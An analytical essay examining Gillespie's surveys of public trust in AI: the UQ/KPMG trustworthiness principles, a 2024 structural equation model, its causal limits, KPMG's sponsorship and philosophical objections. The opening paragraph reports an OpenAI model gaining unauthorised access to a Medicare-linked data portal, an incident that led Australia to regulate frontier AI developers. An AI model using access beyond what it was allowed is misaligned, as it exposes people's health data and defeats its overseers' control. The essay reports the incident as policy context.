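A security breach did more to change the Australian government's course. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law for companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") models and a new regulator to enforce it. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents rapidly, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*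 (2026). They would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

The plan does address cybersecurity, the risk that worried the most people in the 2024 survey. But it targets the companies that build frontier models, while half of the survey's respondents answered questions about AI in healthcare or human resources. The guardrails that Australia shelved were closer to what Gillespie's team asked them about.

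## Gillespie's case for trustworthy AI, and how well the data support it

Gillespie's call for better regulation is part of a larger argument, which she makes to companies as well as governments. In her view, people accept AI when they trust it, and their trust depends mostly on their confidence in institutions, meaning the laws that govern AI and the organisations that build and use it. She concludes that governments and organisations should earn trust by adopting real safeguards, not simply promote the technology.

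A survey can partly test the claims about acceptance and trust, because they describe how people think. The conclusion also depends on a moral premise, that people should trust AI only when it deserves their trust.

### How the argument developed

The University of Queensland (UQ) and KPMG published *Achieving Trustworthy AI*, a guide for organisations, in November 2020 (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020). It divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and humanity. A system has ability if it reliably produces accurate output, and integrity if it respects the law, human rights and ethical principles such as fairness. It has humanity if its designers aim to benefit the people it affects and, at a minimum, avoid harming them. In that year's survey, 56% of Australians agreed that AI systems produce accurate output, but 67% were unconvinced that they operate with integrity and humanity.

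The guide turns these ideas into 22 principles covering an organisation's strategy, data, algorithms, security, legal duties and ethics. One principle, contestability, means that anyone affected by an AI system can challenge the outcome through a fair human review. The guide also cites "robodebt", in which Australia's welfare agency used automated decisions to calculate and recover overpayments. Errors in the scheme harmed citizens and led to a class action. Under contestability, someone who received a wrong debt notice could have asked an official to check the calculation and cancel the notice.

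After the five-country survey of 2021, Gillespie recommended independent ethical review boards, according to UQ Business School's *Trust issues* (2021). In the 2022 survey, 97% of people said that principles such as accuracy and privacy mattered to their trust. Few people would say that these don't matter, and respondents could endorse them all without giving anything up. The finding therefore shows that the principles are uncontroversial, but it doesn't help an organisation with a limited budget decide which to put first.

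There was also little academic evidence about institutions. In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues examined 102 publications from the two decades to 2020. Of the 58 empirical papers, 47 reported experiments, many of them on features of the AI system, such as its accuracy or how human it seemed. The case for governance rested on conceptual arguments and a national survey. Gillespie's argument therefore depends largely on her own later surveys, and above all on a statistical model of the 2024 data.

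### The 2024 model

The model is a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly several survey measures are associated with one another at once. It uses answers from 46,524 people and has four predictors of trust and acceptance:

- institutions: the belief that current safeguards are adequate, and confidence in governments, companies, universities and health organisations to use AI in the public interest
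- benefits: how far people expect AI to bring a range of benefits
- AI literacy: knowledge of AI, training in it and confidence in using it
- risks: how concerned people are about a range of harms

"Trust" in the model combines willingness to trust AI with the belief that it is trustworthy, two things that Gillespie otherwise keeps apart.

The association between confidence in institutions and trust in AI is 0.62, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers are spread. If two people differ by one standard deviation in their confidence in institutions but match on the other predictors, the model predicts that their trust will differ by 0.62 standard deviations.

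Trust has an association of 0.43 with acceptance. Multiplying 0.62 by 0.43 gives about 0.27, the indirect association between institutions and acceptance through trust. Institutions also have a direct association of 0.17 with acceptance, so the total is about 0.44. The table repeats this calculation for each predictor.

| Predictor | Association with trust | With acceptance, through trust | With acceptance, directly | With acceptance, total |
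|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Risks | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Institutions are nearly three times as strongly associated with trust as benefits are (0.62 for institutions), but their lead is much smaller for acceptance (0.44 against 0.32). If the associations are causal, a company that only wants people to accept its AI could make substantial progress by making it more useful. Gillespie also recommends this, but the acceptance figures suggest that safeguards are less dominant than the trust figure implies.

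People may still care about risks even though the figure for them is small, because that figure comes from comparing people with the same confidence in institutions. If a data leak makes a woman worry more about privacy and also lose faith in technology companies, the model will attribute much of her lost trust in AI to her lower confidence in institutions.

### Do institutions cause trust?

Gillespie and colleagues write in their method notes that causality "cannot and should not be inferred", because the data are self-reports collected at one point in time. Yet elsewhere in the report they call the predictors "drivers" and describe their "influence" on trust. Their advice depends on a causal interpretation, since better safeguards will raise trust only if confidence in safeguards is a cause of trust.

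Trust in AI could also lead people to believe the law is adequate, rather than the reverse. Someone who has used a chatbot happily for a year may trust it and assume this without checking. Or both could reflect a general tendency to trust companies, officials and software alike.

Another problem is that some of the questions about safeguards come close to measuring trust itself. One is whether there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Another is whether current law helps to make AI use safe, while one of the model's measures of trust is agreement that AI applications are "safe and secure to use". Someone who thinks AI is safe will probably agree with both of these last two, even if, like most respondents, they know of no AI law.

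This overlap could be part of the reason the model fits so well. The four predictors, with small adjustments for education and type of economy, explain 79% of the variation in trust and 72% in acceptance, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes. Re-estimating the model without the "comfortable" question would give some idea of how much the overlap matters.

Gillespie and her colleagues can reply that a similar model fitted the 2022 data. This second result makes it very unlikely that the associations arose by chance, and shows that they extend well beyond the 17 countries of the earlier survey. But questions that overlap would produce associations in both surveys. A good fit also does not establish the direction of cause, because a model with some of its arrows reversed can often fit the same data equally well.

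The change between the two surveys allows a rough test. In the 17 countries surveyed both times, people became less willing to rely on AI, but their average ratings of safeguards and their own knowledge did not change. Expected benefits stayed the same in most countries, and concern about risks rose only from 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5. Something else must have lowered trust, perhaps a loss of confidence in companies or governments, which the comparison over time doesn't cover.

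The published country averages suggest the same conclusion. Across the 17 countries, the correlation between the change in the safeguards rating and the change in willingness to rely on AI is only about 0.3. The Japanese, whose willingness to rely on AI fell the most, rated their safeguards slightly higher than before. South Koreans' rating of safeguards rose the most, yet they were no more willing to rely on AI. With so few countries and such rounded figures, the data could easily miss a real effect. Still, the model seems better at distinguishing trusting people from wary ones than at explaining why a whole population's trust changes.

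Still, institutions plausibly affect trust. Airline passengers board without inspecting the engines because they assume someone competent has done so. But the survey can't show how much trust a new AI law would create. An experiment could give a better estimate. For instance, researchers could explain people's legal protections to a random half of a group, then measure how much each half relied on the same AI tool.

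### Would assurance change what people do?

Gillespie advises organisations to adopt assurance mechanisms, steps that show their AI use is responsible. Organisations can do this without waiting for new laws. Lockey told UQ Business School that good governance is already well understood and that "there is nothing to prevent an organisation from putting these in place today".

The 2024 survey asked people whether they would be more willing to trust an AI system under eight conditions. On average, 83% agreed.

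| More willing to trust an AI system if ... | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having the system use their data | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| The organisation trains employees to use it safely and responsibly | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
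| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party provides assurance | 74% |

Support was high in every country surveyed, from 69% in Japan to 89% in Türkiye and Nigeria. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, it rose from 72% to 80%, increasing in every one. When the University of Melbourne announced the results, Gillespie spoke of "a growing need for reassurance", which fits the rise in worry over the same period.

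The answers are a poor guide to how much trust these mechanisms would create. Someone who went from completely to mostly unwilling would count as "more willing" but still wouldn't use the system. Seven of the eight conditions are within four percentage points of one another, so the survey hardly helps an organisation choose between them. Third-party assurance may have scored lower partly because the question didn't specify who the third party was or what it would check.

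People also don't always act as they say they would, and they can want safeguards on AI without being careful themselves. Most respondents wanted someone to monitor AI's accuracy, but two-thirds of employees who use AI admitted relying on its output without evaluating it. These figures cover different groups, though, and some employees may assume that somebody else has checked the output.

Experiments show a similar gap between trust and reliance, in both directions. Lockey and colleagues describe one in which teams playing a street game often ignored entirely accurate automated advice, although the organisers had told them they needed it to progress. Another study found that people may follow an AI system's instructions even when they consider it untrustworthy.

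Among the eight conditions, human control has the best experimental support. In a series of experiments, people were reluctant to use medical care provided by AI unless the AI supported a human provider's decision. The evidence on openness is more mixed. When an AI grading tool disappointed students, explaining the procedure and its fairness reduced the loss of trust, but further detail on how the tool had calculated the raw grade did not help. None of these studies tested an outside audit or a right to opt out, so for those two conditions Gillespie's case relies on what people say they would do.

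### KPMG's interest in the findings

KPMG, which helps fund Gillespie's research and her position, also advises clients on AI. Three KPMG employees co-wrote the 2020 guide, in which KPMG's James Mabbott warned that without strong trust, AI technologies "will cost more and be slower to market".

KPMG sells help with trustworthy AI, so it benefits from evidence that the public demands trustworthy AI. This commercial connection was clearest in 2025. In the university's announcement, David Rowlands, KPMG International's global head of AI, said that people want assurance over the AI systems they use and that KPMG's "Trusted AI" approach makes trust "measurable for clients". Rowlands and Mabbott were both in the survey's advisory group.

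The university team's conduct gives some support to its claim of independence. The team published a warning against causal claims, even though this weakens the business case for assurance. It also reported that third-party assurance, the condition closest to an accounting firm's traditional work, ranked last.

Readers have little reason to doubt the percentages, but more reason to check which results the summaries include. Both the executive summary and the advice to organisations mention third-party assurance as a way to build trust without noting its low rank. Both also omit the most popular condition, the right to opt out of data use. This omission may be innocent, because that condition leads the next by only two points and is arguably more a consumer right than a form of assurance. But a sponsor's interests could encourage this kind of emphasis without anyone altering the figures.

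### Trust that AI deserves

An organisation that only wanted adoption could try to make people feel safe without making AI any safer. Some experiments in the review by Lockey and colleagues suggest that this can work. In a study at a copy machine, people complied with requests that came with an explanation, even when the explanation gave no legitimate reason. In another experiment, people were more willing to share private data with a virtual agent that moved naturally and spoke than with one that spoke but stood still, although the moving agent had done nothing to show that it would protect their data better.

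The 2024 model includes people's beliefs about safeguards but no measure of the safeguards themselves, so it can't be used to separate earned trust from trust created by publicity. If an advertising campaign convinced people that the law protected them, their answers would look the same as if a strict new law had done so. The data alone therefore don't favour real safeguards over reassuring publicity.

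Gillespie insists on real safeguards because of her theory of trust. Lockey and colleagues hold that trust needs "good reasons", and that without them it is only hope or blind faith. In the 2025 report, Gillespie and colleagues apply this to countries. They warn against treating low trust in advanced economies as a deficit, and describe it as "appropriate rational caution" given how organisations there use AI, how well rules and standards govern it, and how little many people know about it. They also tell organisations that high trust and high use are not ends in themselves, and that employees should match their trust to what a system can do and to the task.

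For example, an accountant might let an AI tool draft a routine email and send it after a glance, but check every figure when the same tool prepares a tax return. Her trust is well placed if it reflects the tool's actual error rate on each task. She could score low on a general trust scale and still use the tool as she should.

This is the most persuasive part of Gillespie's argument, but her surveys can't show whose trust is well placed. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much people rely on a system with how often it is right. The surveys measure only willingness to rely on AI, so a careful sceptic and someone who has never thought about AI can get the same score. Finland's low trust may be rational caution and India's high trust a fair judgement of AI's benefits there, but the results fit equally well with Finns being too wary and Indians too confident.

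The idea is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the 2025 report, which calls trust "a significant challenge" and suggests ways to strengthen it. They are consistent if the aim is to make AI more trustworthy and let trust follow. A safeguard could then succeed even if trust fell. For example, a label that told patients how often a diagnostic tool misses a tumour might make them warier of it and better at deciding when to ask for a second opinion.

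### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. In their view, trusting someone involves expecting goodwill or a sense of obligation from them, which is why we feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. We only rely on a shelf to hold our books, so if it collapses we may feel annoyed but not betrayed. These philosophers argue that an AI system, like the shelf, has no goodwill or sense of obligation.

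Gillespie's definition of trust can apply to AI because the positive expectation behind trust may concern another entity's behaviour and not only its intentions. According to Lockey and colleagues, people can base their expectations of AI on whether it functions well, is predictable and helps them. None of this requires the system to care about anyone. A philosopher who keeps the word "trust" for relationships between people can still read the same percentages as measures of willingness to rely on AI and share information with it.

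The objection is stronger when something goes wrong. The people robodebt harmed could accuse the government of betraying them, but could hardly accuse the software it used. Talk of trusting AI can hide that difference. The 2020 guide partly avoids the problem by applying ability, integrity and humanity to both the system and the people who develop and deploy it.

The same thought suggests another way to read the 0.62 between confidence in institutions and trust in AI. When people say they trust an AI system, they may partly mean that they trust the company or hospital behind it. Confidence in institutions would then be part of what they mean by trusting AI, not a separate cause of it. Gillespie's advice to make those institutions more trustworthy would still make sense, but a government could no longer use the 0.62 to estimate how much trust it could gain by following that advice.
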